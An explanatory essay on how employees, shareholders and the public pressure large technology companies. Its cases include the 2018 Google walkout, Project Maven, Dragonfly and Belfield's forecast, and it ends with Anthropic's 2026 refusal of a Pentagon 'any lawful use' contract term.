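# Employee, shareholder and public activism as a check on large technology companies: evidence and limits

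## What counts as activism against a technology company?

Activism against a technology company is an attempt by people without authority over the company to change what it builds, sells or does. They may work there, own some of its shares, use its products or live near its buildings. Since about 2016, activists have tried to stop companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft from selling software to armies, police forces and immigration agencies, and more recently from putting data centres in particular towns. Their methods include petitions, walkouts, shareholder votes and boycotts.

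### Employees, shareholders and the public

Employee activism is individual or collective action by a company's workers to change its conduct on matters beyond their own pay and conditions. In 2018, for example, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analyses drone footage. "Workers" here includes more than salaried engineers. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) draws on an archive of protests that also covers contractors, gig workers and academics. But protests over ethics come mostly from white-collar workers. About half of the archive's white-collar entries are tagged "ethics", compared with fewer than one in ten blue-collar entries.

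Shareholder activism is investors' use of votes, formal proposals, private talks or share sales to change a company's conduct. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on a resolution to have the board report publicly on how the company was preparing for climate change and cutting its use of fossil fuels. The resolution failed, with about 30% of votes in favour. Boag and colleagues recount that Amazon employees had publicly backed it, which shows that employee and shareholder activism can easily overlap.

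A public campaign is organised pressure by people outside the company, such as users, advertisers, residents and advocacy groups. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) gives an example from Peculiar, Missouri, where the developer Diode Ventures faced opposition to a proposed $1.5 billion data centre.

### Where activism shades into other things

Workers also protest on their own behalf. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for guaranteed severance pay and for voluntary buyouts before any compulsory layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). This is a familiar kind of labour dispute, in which the signers would benefit from their own demands. The Maven petitioners, who had little to gain personally, objected to what the technology might do to people who would never deal with Google.

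The distinction matters when reading statistics about "tech worker activism", because many of the protests included in them concern the workplace. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) collected 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers. Pay, benefits and employment status were the largest single cause, at 28%, while anti-war and pro-Palestinian protests together made up 14%. Some causes, such as race and sex discrimination, are hard to classify because they concern both the protesters' own treatment and that of people the company never hired.

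Writers disagree on whether activism includes lobbying, litigation and whistleblowing. Lobbyists try to change the law, litigants ask a court to compel the company, and whistleblowers disclose what the company has kept hidden, as the former Facebook data scientist Frances Haugen did with its internal research. Abdalla's definition covers all of these, as well as quitting in protest; leaks to the press and lawsuits make up more than a third of the actions in the newspaper collection. Boag and colleagues could not fit lawsuits into the classification of non-violent action they used, because lawsuits rely on legal power rather than the power of labour. Although the same people often petition and sue, the narrower usage has a practical advantage. Unlike a petition, a court order binds a company, so a study that mixes the two will overstate what petitions can do.

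### Who can formally decide

Executives decide what a company builds, which customers it accepts and whom it hires. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the board. Where every share carries one vote, whoever can assemble a majority has control. But several technology companies, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. When Google employees pressed their demands again in 2019, they appealed to co-founder Larry Page by name. "Larry controls Alphabet's board and has the individual authority to make changes," they wrote, in a letter that Packt Hub quoted.

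Governments have a different kind of power. Legislatures can ban a product, regulators can fine a company or block a merger, and courts can order it to stop a practice. A government is often also a large customer and can set terms in its contracts. Courts, regulators and boards are formal checks because each has legal power to stop or punish the company.

Activism is an informal check on a company, meaning pressure that may change a decision without any legal power to compel it. An engineer can refuse an assignment or resign, but a manager can give the work to somebody else. An investor can put a proposal to the annual meeting, but in the United States the result is usually advisory, even when the proposal wins. Residents can vote out a town council that approves a data centre, but not the company's directors. Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from the AI company Clarifai in 2019 over its military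 work, said that "tech workers have a lot of power, but tech executives have more." O'Sullivan preferred legislation, as Maldonado (2019) reported in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*.

### Five levels of result

Since activists cannot order an outcome, what they obtain comes in degrees. Five levels are worth keeping apart:

1. Acknowledgement: executives admit that the complaint exists, or that it has some merit.
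2. Promise: the company announces that it will do something.
3. Changed decision: a policy, contract or product is actually different.
4. Change that lasts: the new decision survives after attention has moved elsewhere.
5. Less harm: the people whom the protest was meant to help are better off.

A company can skip a level, as when executives drop a contract without admitting that the protesters had a point. It may also apologize sincerely and then change nothing. Any step towards what activists demand is a concession, whatever its level and whether or not the company credits the activists.

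### The Google walkout of November 2018

The walkout at Google on 1 November 2018 is a useful case for this scale because the organisers wrote down five demands and reporters checked on them a year later. It is less clearly a case of employee activism, because most of the demands concerned the protesters' own workplace, although they also covered contractors and asked for a change in who governs the company.

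A week earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, the former head of its Android business, a $90 million exit package despite finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. According to Fortune, Rubin said the article contained numerous inaccuracies. Claire Stapleton, then at YouTube, wrote to an internal mailing list for women and suggested that its members do something. Within days they had a shared document of grievances and a plan. At 11:10 a.m. local time, employees in offices around the world left their desks.

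The usual turnout figure for the Google walkout, 20,000 people, comes from the organisers, who also counted 50 offices, according to Engadget's *Google Walkout protest included 20,000 participants Friday* (2018). An agency photo caption from the day gives the turnout only as "several thousand". If the higher figure is right, turnout equalled about a fifth of Alphabet's staff at the time.

The table lists the demands next to Google's responses, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) reported them a year later. The last column applies the five levels.

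| Demand | Google's response after a year | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| End forced arbitration for everyone, including temporary workers and contractors; let staff bring a co-worker to meetings with human resources | Made arbitration optional for all full-time employees; allowed companions, but each employee may serve as one only twice a year | Changed decision, in part |
| End inequity in pay and opportunity; open pay data by race, ethnicity and gender to all staff | Repeated earlier diversity goals and promised diverse shortlists for most senior posts; gave no answer on pay data | Promise |
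| Publish a report on sexual harassment at the company | Agreed to a private, internal report | Promise of something smaller |
| Create one clear, anonymous process for reporting misconduct, open to contractors | Promised to look at revamping the process and to set up a dedicated team; left outside firms to run their own processes for contract workers | Promise |
| Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive; put an employee on the board | Left the officer's role as it was; gave no answer on the board seat | None |

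The fifth demand is the only one that would have given employees formal power, and Google conceded nothing on it.

A week after the walkout, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised in a message to all staff, *A note to our employees*, and wrote that "we have not always gotten everything right". The message also contained most of the promises.

It also contained the first step on arbitration, the one demand on which the company clearly changed course. A forced arbitration clause in an employment contract requires workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Critics object that this keeps misconduct out of public view. Pichai made arbitration optional, but only for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. The change did not cover discrimination claims, which the organisers had also named. Facebook made a similar change a day later (Fortune, 2018).

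In February 2019 Google went further and dropped the arbitration requirement for all worker disputes, effective 21 March. But employees who had already settled a dispute could not reopen it, according to KTVU's *Google to end forced arbitration for all worker disputes* (2019), and the change did not cover other Alphabet companies such as Waymo, which develops self-driving cars.

The walkout's role in these changes is less clear than the order of events suggests. ITPro's *Google employees win class action rights after long-fought fight* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that a team had studied the question since the protests and preferred one blanket change to a growing list of exceptions. But some of the organisers had also turned to lobbying, and a group under Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif ran phone banks and travelled to Washington to support a bill against mandatory arbitration nationwide.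 Google made its February announcement days before Gupta was due to appear with members of Congress to introduce the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists*. Alphabet shareholders had also begun suing its directors in January over the same revelations. The walkout very probably mattered, since the first concession came a week later and addressed one of its demands. But nobody outside the company can tell what Google would have done about the remaining disputes without the lobbying and the lawsuits.

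A walkout began the change, which has lasted for years, and legally binding settlements helped keep part of it in place. The shareholders' suits ended in a 2020 settlement under which Alphabet committed $310 million to diversity programmes. The settlement's terms included an end to mandatory arbitration of harassment, discrimination and retaliation disputes, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. Alphabet extended the policy to Waymo and to its health company Verily at the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Reaches $310 Million Settlement In Misconduct Case*. Google later settled a separate race discrimination suit for $50 million, HR Dive reported, and agreed not to require arbitration of employment disputes or enforce old agreements that required it through August 2026, a date that has now passed.

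There is almost no evidence on the fifth level. Fewer people may suffer harassment at Google than in 2018, or more of those who do may get a fair hearing. The organisers demanded a public report, which would have helped outsiders judge, but Google agreed only to an internal one.

### What "company backs down" can mean

On 8 November 2018, the day of Pichai's message, Fortune ran a Bloomberg story headlined *Google Ends Forced Arbitration After Employee Walkout* (2018). The change described in the story applied only to harassment and assault claims. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought Google had met the demand, but it did not drop the arbitration requirement for other disputes until more than three months later.

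News of this sort is often accurate but easy to misread. "Company backs down" would have been a fair headline for Pichai's apology, the promise of a new reporting process, or the new arbitration rule, though the first was an acknowledgement, the second a promise and the third a changed decision. All three make news on the day they are announced, when nobody can yet know whether a change will last. The organisers praised the February announcement but said they would not celebrate until the new terms appeared in employees' agreements, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Google to end forced arbitration for all worker disputes*. A sensible test for other cases is to ask which contract, policy or product has already changed, and whom the change leaves out.

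### How the protests grew, 2016 to 2019

Google employees had challenged the company more quietly before. In 2010 a group of them drafted a petition against a rule requiring users of the Google Plus social network to give their real names, which they argued would endanger vulnerable people. Long private talks followed, and Google eventually dropped the rule. Liz Fong-Jones, who took part, told the Los Angeles Times that this worked because managers trusted employees not to "spill the dirty laundry".

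The arguments became public after Donald Trump was elected in November 2016. During the campaign, he had spoken of a database to track Muslims in the United States. More than 50 IBM engineers signed a public letter asking for the right to refuse government contracts that violated civil liberties, and 2,843 technology workers signed the Never Again pledge in December, promising not to build databases that would single people out by religion or national origin. Until then, Twitter had been the only large technology firm to publicly oppose such a registry. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments. Boag and colleagues count the pledge as a success. The administration did not pursue a registry, but it is unknown whether it would have done so otherwise.

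The protests of 2017 were still small. In January about 70 people, some of them employees of large technology companies, demonstrated at the data company Palantir over its work for the immigration authorities. In 2018, after the dispute over Project Maven, Google staff learned of Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company had kept secret from most of them. "To make ethical choices, Googlers need to know what we're building," they wrote to executives in August. The walkout came less than three months later.

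Employee protests spread during 2019. About 200 employees of the video game company Riot Games walked out in May over mandatory arbitration, and one organiser said Google's example had helped them choose a walkout. In September, almost 1,800 Amazon employees walked out over climate change. Staff at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub called for an end to contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Irene Knapp, a senior engineer who left Google that year, attributed the trend partly to pay, saying technology workers earn enough to afford a strong ethical stance.

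None of this was visible in Alphabet's financial results. In the year after the walkout, the company set new records for quarterly revenue and profit, and in April 2019 it reported that its workforce had grown by more than a fifth in twelve months.

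## How can people with no authority over a company change its decisions?

Google changed its arbitration rules after the 2018 walkout, although the walkout had caused no visible loss of business. Expecting a loss can be enough to make executives give way, because staff may resign, customers may leave or a regulator may take an interest. Theories of activism against companies try to explain where that expectation comes from and when it is strong enough to change a decision.

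### Exit, voice and private politics

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways people can respond when an organisation disappoints them. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and readier to complain. Organisations take complaints more seriously when the person complaining could easily go elsewhere. But if the sharpest critics do leave, the people who remain may raise fewer complaints.

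Freeman and Medoff (1979), in *The Two Faces of Unionism*, applied Hirschman's idea to the workplace and gave two reasons why workers need to complain together. Better lighting or safer machines benefit everyone, so each worker is tempted to leave the complaining to others. The employer can also fire whoever speaks up. Freeman and Medoff therefore thought voice could be effective only if workers were protected from dismissal, and they noted that American courts protected workers who acted together but not an individual who protested alone.

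Both problems are worse when the protest is about ethics. An engineer who refuses to work on drone software takes a personal risk for the benefit of strangers. A petition with thousands of names reduces the risk to each signer, since a company cannot easily fire everyone who signed.

Freeman and Medoff argued that a firm without a union responds mainly to "marginal" workers, those who will leave if conditions get worse. It can largely ignore people whose skills or circumstances tie them to the job. Lewin objected that they had stressed employees' voice and neglected power. This objection matters even more for activists without a union, because executives can find a petition well argued and still not act on it.

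People outside the company have no job to leave, so they have to apply pressure in other ways. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) uses the term "private politics" for attempts to force a company to change its practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. Before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, in its dispensing machines. Instead of lobbying governments for a ban, Greenpeace published a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola promised to stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Games.

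In the theoretical paper *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), Baron traced the activist's influence to the possibility that the public will support the cause. A company may therefore give in before any boycott starts. Baron's later article compares this to the presidential veto, which is rare partly because Congress changes bills to avoid it. Most boycotts probably fail, but counting boycotts misses the companies that changed course to avoid one.

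### Withdrawing scarce labour

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply (quoted in Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). When specialists refuse an assignment or threaten to resign, the company has to find others with the same skills, which can take months. Meanwhile the project falls behind schedule, or managers take people off other work. If the delay would cost more than the project is worth, the company saves money by dropping the project.

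Researchers can also refuse to work with an institution that does not employ them. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would boycott all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The institute soon said that it would not work on such weapons. This looks like a quick success for the boycott, though the institute may never have intended to develop them.

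Withdrawing labour fails when the company can easily replace the protesters or when managers doubt that they will leave. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, point out that many technology workers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie their immigration status to their employer. An engineer on such a visa may feel as strongly as a colleague who can easily change jobs, but cannot threaten to leave as credibly.

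### Disclosing hidden facts

People can object to a project only if they know about it, so Google staff could not protest against Dragonfly until its existence was revealed. Disclosure seldom harms a company much by itself, but it gives other employees, customers, investors and officials a reason to act.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites an earlier finding by King and Sarah Soule that protests hurt a company's share price more when they revealed something unexpected about it. A leak that confirms what everyone already assumed will probably achieve less than one that reveals something new.

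Companies can use non-disclosure agreements to prevent disclosure, and Belfield notes that these limit what workers can say even after they leave. A less deliberate obstacle is that engineers may not know what their work is for, so they cannot disclose it. Sum and colleagues cite research by Widder and others on how software passes through long supply chains in separate modules, which leaves engineers feeling remote from its eventual uses.

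### Damaging a reputation with customers and recruits

Baron's example of a successful campaign is Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell over the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure that Shell UK planned to sink at sea. Fourteen Greenpeace activists occupied it with nine journalists alongside, and German television covered the three-week occupation extensively. In June, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30%, and Shell UK abandoned the plan before the end of the month. Motorists could easily punish the company by using another station. Shell's German chairman had said that studies favoured deep-sea disposal on environmental grounds, but the campaign succeeded without Greenpeace having to prove him wrong.

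Jesse Jackson's campaign against the brewer Anheuser-Busch failed even though customers could easily switch beers. In 1982 Jackson demanded that the company place 15% of its bank deposits, distribution and purchasing with Black-owned businesses, in line with Black customers' share of its sales. The company already had $10 million in minority-owned banks and two Black board members. It sent one of them, Wayman Smith, to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson was speaking, and after a stalemate Jackson withdrew his criticism. Easy switching is therefore not enough for a campaign to succeed if the company has a good answer to the complaint.

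Customers who say they are boycotting a company may still buy from it. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* describes an analysis by Northwestern University sociologist Brayden King and others, which found that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who had not supported it. King therefore distinguishes market disruption, which affects a company's sales or finance, from "mediated disruption", which damages its image through third parties such as the press. His 2008 paper *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. It found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined.

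King's 2011 study found that companies with high reputation rankings suffered less initial market disruption from a boycott but attracted more media coverage. Celebrity endorsements of a boycott and public demonstrations also increased coverage but did not affect the share price.

A bad reputation should also put off recruits, since an engineer with several offers can avoid a company as easily as a driver can avoid a petrol station. King's boycott studies do not test this.

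Reputational pressure is weaker against companies that sell mainly to governments and other businesses. Belfield expected Google to be more sensitive to public opinion than Palantir, which depends on a few large clients. Companies can also weaken the pressure by answering activists with what McDonnell and King call "prosocial claims", publicity about their good works that dilutes the accusation without addressing it. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out", because so many campaigns are competing for attention.

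### Alarming investors

A protest can lower a company's share price if it leads investors to expect lower earnings or more risk. According to BYU News, King and Soule examined protests over a 28-year period and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.4 to 1.0%, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after. Executives notice these falls, partly because many of them own shares.

Activism can also affect companies more slowly, through the analysts who rate them for risk. The Scholars Strategy Network summarises a study by King and a co-author in which firms that faced many challenges from environmental activists received worse ratings for environmental risk, and their financial performance then suffered.

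King's 2011 study found that larger companies were more vulnerable to both kinds of disruption, but that spare resources protected companies from market disruption. Large technology companies such as Alphabet have both size and spare resources, so the evidence on how vulnerable they are is mixed. Investor pressure fails when the share price soon recovers, or when founders hold enough votes to ignore unhappy shareholders.

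### Prompting regulators or courts to act

A campaign or a leak can give officials evidence, or a political reason to use it. The company may then face a formal check, such as a regulator's inquiry or a court case, and executives may concede early to avoid that. Officials can also add to informal pressure. During the Brent Spar dispute, the mayor of Leipzig banned Shell petrol from city vehicles, and Germany's economics minister said the ministry would join the boycott.

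Boycotts can also lead politicians to distance themselves from a company. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises a study in which politicians returned a larger share of a company's campaign donations after activists boycotted it.

Governments are poor allies for activists when they want the disputed product themselves. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often have reason to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them, and that this is especially visible in the United States and China. Campaigns aimed at companies may even make regulation less likely. McDonnell (2021) suggests in *Do social movements improve corporate behavior?* that because such campaigns are relatively easy to start, they may draw people away from the long effort that comprehensive legislation needs.

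### A rule for when companies give way

All five routes raise the cost of refusing. Whether the company concedes also depends on what it would have to give up. A simple rule puts the two together:

**Concede if H > V + F**

H is the company's expected loss from holding out, V is the value to the company of the contested decision, and F is the expected loss from encouraging further demands. To estimate H, managers would multiply each possible loss by its probability and add the results. They should count only losses that a concession would prevent, which excludes the departure of an engineer who intends to leave anyway.

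The rule simplifies a model by the political scientist Joseph Luders. In *Local Struggles* (2012), he used case studies of the American civil rights movement to examine how its targets weighed the cost of disruption against the cost of concession. According to the model, as Turner and De Fazio set it out in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, targets concede when the cost of disruption is high and the cost of concession is low, and resist when the reverse is true. If both costs are high, they vacillate between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both are low, they follow local custom.

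Splitting the cost of concession into V and F helps explain why a company may fight hard over a contract that earns it little. Its executives may worry less about the lost revenue than about what the staff will ask for next. Earlier campaigns give them some reason to worry. Jackson reached more modest agreements with Coca-Cola, Seven Up and Heublein before turning to Anheuser-Busch. Greenpeace praised BP in the late 1990s for its stance on climate change, and activists later used that green image against the company's plans to drill in the Arctic. One campaigner told *The Wall Street Journal* that BP's branding had given Greenpeace the impetus to make it "fulfill the implicit promises".

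People do not always decide by weighing the cost of conceding against the cost of resisting. Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's model on the Northern Ireland government of 1968, where the home affairs minister, William Craig, faced high costs whether he conceded to the civil rights movement or resisted it. The model predicted that he would vacillate, but he resisted throughout and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also include ideology and emotion.

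A chief executive may also feel a duty to supply the armed forces, or simply dislike giving in to staff. An analyst could add these motives to V, but doing so after the outcome is known can make the rule fit any result. The rule is more useful for comparing cases in advance.

### The same petition in two companies

Suppose that at each of two companies, 3,000 employees sign a petition asking their employer to drop a government contract. One company has a small contract and struggles to hire, while the other has a strategic contract and is laying people off. All the figures in the table are invented.

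| Invented figures | Small contract, tight labour market | Strategic contract, amid layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations that a concession would prevent | 80 | 20 |
| Cost of replacing each person | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of resignations | $32 million | $2 million |
| Damage to reputation (10% chance of losing $50 million) | $5 million | $5 million |
| **H: expected cost of holding out** | **$37 million** | **$7 million** |
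| V: value of the contract | $15 million | $600 million |
| F: further demands (20% chance of losing $40 million or $200 million) | $8 million | $40 million |
| **V + F: cost of conceding** | **$23 million** | **$640 million** |
| Result | Concedes | Holds out |

Both companies receive the same petition, but the second receives it during layoffs, when fewer signers dare to resign and those who do are cheaper to replace. The second company also has far more to lose by conceding.

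If the conditions are swapped, the company refuses in both cases. With the strategic contract in a tight labour market, holding out would cost it $37 million and giving in would cost $640 million. About 1,590 people, more than half of those who signed, would have to resign to change its decision. With the small contract amid layoffs, just over 180 resignations would be enough. In this example, a tight labour market makes the company give in over the small contract but not the large one.

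Real managers have no such table and must guess. A petition works partly by changing that guess, because managers learn from it how many people object, though not how many would leave. Managers can also look for a smaller concession than meeting the whole demand, as Google did with its first, partial change on arbitration.

### Belfield's forecast

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked in 2020 whether the AI community's early successes would last. Belfield used "AI community" to mean mainly researchers and engineers in company and university labs, along with campaigners and some other technology workers.

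Belfield looks at this community in two ways. It is an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a common policy aim, like the nuclear strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its members are also employees with bargaining power, which depends on how much loss each side can impose on the other if they fail to agree, and how well it can bear its own losses. Belfield took five conditions for success from earlier research on each.

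| Condition for success | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *As experts* | | |
| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | Met | Likely to last, with less novelty |
| Experts have access to decision-makers | Met | Likely to last |
| The issue suits technical evidence and existing institutions | Mostly met; no data on harm from autonomous weapons | Likely to last |
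| Experts act at an early or technical stage | Met | Harder as the terms of debate become fixed |
| Experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Fairly well met | Unclear, especially on military work |
| *As employees* | | |
| Products expose the company to pressure | Met: they need constant upkeep and serve consumers | Little change |
| The structure of bargaining helps workers | Not met: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Likely to stay unfavourable |
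| Production depends on skilled staff | Met | Weaker if work moves from research to implementation |
| Labour is scarce | Met | Uncertain: more graduates, but perhaps more demand |
| Workers are committed to collective action | Fairly well met | Uncertain as the community grows |

Belfield also suggested, more tentatively, that employees could act as a "veto player", someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The company's management and the US government seemed to have assumed that they would settle military AI between themselves, but employees turned out to be a third party to the decision. The comparison is imperfect because employees have a veto only while the company cannot staff the work without them, whereas a legislative chamber's veto does not depend on how many people want to replace its members.

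The forecast therefore depends on whether talent would stay scarce and whether the community would stay united. Belfield named these as the main questions for research.

### Scarce talent and shared culture by 2026

Technology workers in general have become less scarce. Sum and colleagues describe more outsourcing, more frequent retaliation against organisers, and mass layoffs that now reach engineers, which they link partly to the adoption of AI. The July 2026 petition for guaranteed severance pay suggests that many Google employees were worried about losing their jobs.

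This leaves the question open for AI specialists, a much smaller group. Estimates of their number around 2020 ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. Reis argued in November 2025 that researchers and engineers in AI laboratories may have more specialised skills, mobility and freedom than artists, gig workers and contract workers, though the same could be said of most software engineers. It is plausible that Belfield's assumption still holds for people whom rival laboratories compete to hire but has become doubtful for the far larger number of engineers who can sign a petition. If so, executives could worry more about 20 specialists threatening to leave than about several thousand signatures.

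The evidence on shared culture is weaker. In 2020 Belfield thought activism had paused, "and perhaps lastingly complicated", relations between the US military and technology companies. Reis reports that large AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from staff, but relies partly on material from outside academic journals. Staff may resist less because they have changed their minds about military work, which would mean that the community is less united than Belfield hoped. Or they may object as much as before but fear for their jobs, which would mean that the community has lost bargaining power.

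Some technology workers remain committed to activism. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 American organisers and found people still trying to build solidarity across jobs and workplaces. Because they chose to interview organisers, the study cannot show how common such commitment is.

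Belfield was largely right that the structure of bargaining would remain unfavourable to workers. Some technology workers have formed unions since 2019, including the Alphabet Workers Union. But that is a minority union, and Sum and colleagues note that minority unions cannot negotiate collective agreements.

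## Did employee protest limit military use of AI at Google and OpenAI?

Google employees ended their company's part in one Pentagon AI project in 2018. In 2026 they failed to stop a much broader deal, and by then Google had dropped the pledge on weapons it made after the first protest. OpenAI's staff and customers could not stop a similar deal either, but within three days the company agreed to add limits on surveillance.

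### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the analysis of drone video. Machine learning software would pick out people, vehicles and buildings, so that analysts did not have to watch every hour of footage. Google's executives told staff that the company's part was worth only $9 million and served non-offensive purposes. Critics replied that an army can use the same analysis to decide whom to bomb.

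An organiser using the pseudonym Kim described the campaign soon afterwards to Ben Tarnoff, a technology worker and writer. Objections began around September 2017. Staff from several teams, including Google Cloud and DeepMind, first took them to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. The objectors then wrote about the project on Google's internal social network and helped draft an open letter to Sundar Pichai. About 100 people signed it on the first evening and 1,000 within a day. Tarnoff reports a final total of nearly 5,000 signatures and dozens of resignations, but press reports in May 2018 put the resignations at about a dozen.

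Management responded mainly by holding meetings, including three two-hour sessions open to every employee, one each for the American, European and Asian offices. Meanwhile, workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed a petition against the contract, and academics published a letter supporting the campaign. Its signers included Terry Winograd, who had been Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral adviser.

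Kim thought the exposure of misleading statements hurt executives as much as anything the organisers did. On 12 April the trade publication Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the Pentagon. It was also part of Google's attempt to win the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a military cloud project worth up to $10 billion. Staff also learned that managers expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year.

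On 1 June 2018 Greene told a company meeting that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired. Kim said the announcement was a huge surprise because some organisers had begun to lose heart. Google did not cancel the existing contract, which could run until March 2019, so the organisers did not get everything they wanted.

The case for crediting the protest is strong. Google gave up a project that it expected to grow almost thirtyfold, with no obvious commercial reason to do so. Greene reportedly told the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Under the rule set out earlier, a company concedes if H > V + F. Including the later work, the value of the contested decision (V) was far more than $9 million, so the employees must have made holding out look very damaging, probably because Google was competing hard for AI researchers at the time.

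### The AI Principles, JEDI and Dragonfly

A week later, on 7 June, Google published its AI Principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The ban covered technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). But Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

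Maven fell between the forbidden and the permitted work, since software that labels objects in a video is not itself a weapon. Google also judged its own compliance with the principles. Employees could object that a contract broke them, but could not take the complaint to a court or regulator.

Google's AI principles influenced at least one large decision, or gave the company a respectable reason for it. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the JEDI contract, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also said that parts of the contract went beyond its government security certifications, a problem unrelated to the protest. Many observers expected Amazon to win anyway, so Google may have given up a contract it had little chance of winning.

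The end of Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China, is even harder to attribute to employee protest. About 1,400 employees signed the August 2018 letter asking for more openness, and several people resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. But Vice President Mike Pence also called on Google to end the project, and members of Congress questioned Pichai about it. Google's privacy staff objected that the project's engineers had not told them they were using search data from a Chinese website. Google cut off the engineers' access to that data by December, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. The employees had allies with formal power, who may have influenced the decision more than the letter did.

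### Maven after Google

Maven itself continued. Palantir took over much of the work and became the main contractor. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video with other intelligence to help officers find targets. A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

The protest displaced the work to another supplier. It changed what Google did and may have delayed the Pentagon, but it did not keep AI out of the analysis of drone footage. Kim had often heard the objection that someone else would build the system if Google refused, and replied that a refusal at one company gives workers elsewhere the confidence to refuse as well. That would protect people only if the refusals spread to every capable supplier, and they did not spread to Palantir.

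Google also moved back towards defence work. Microsoft won the JEDI contract in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled the project in 2021 and divided its replacement among Google and three other companies in December 2022. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, less than seven years after making it. In a post announcing the revision, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together.

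Five months later, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had removed its own ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. More than 400 pages of the contract paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to brief officials on the progress of their models. By then, the debate at the leading AI companies was more about the terms of military work than about whether to do it.

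### Anthropic refuses the "any lawful use" term

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the new term by 27 February. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion.

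On 27 February the administration announced that it would treat Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic's own executives decided to refuse the term, so the refusal was not a concession to protesters. But the government's response changed the position of protesters at other companies, because any company that gave in to its staff and rejected the term could now expect to lose more than one contract.

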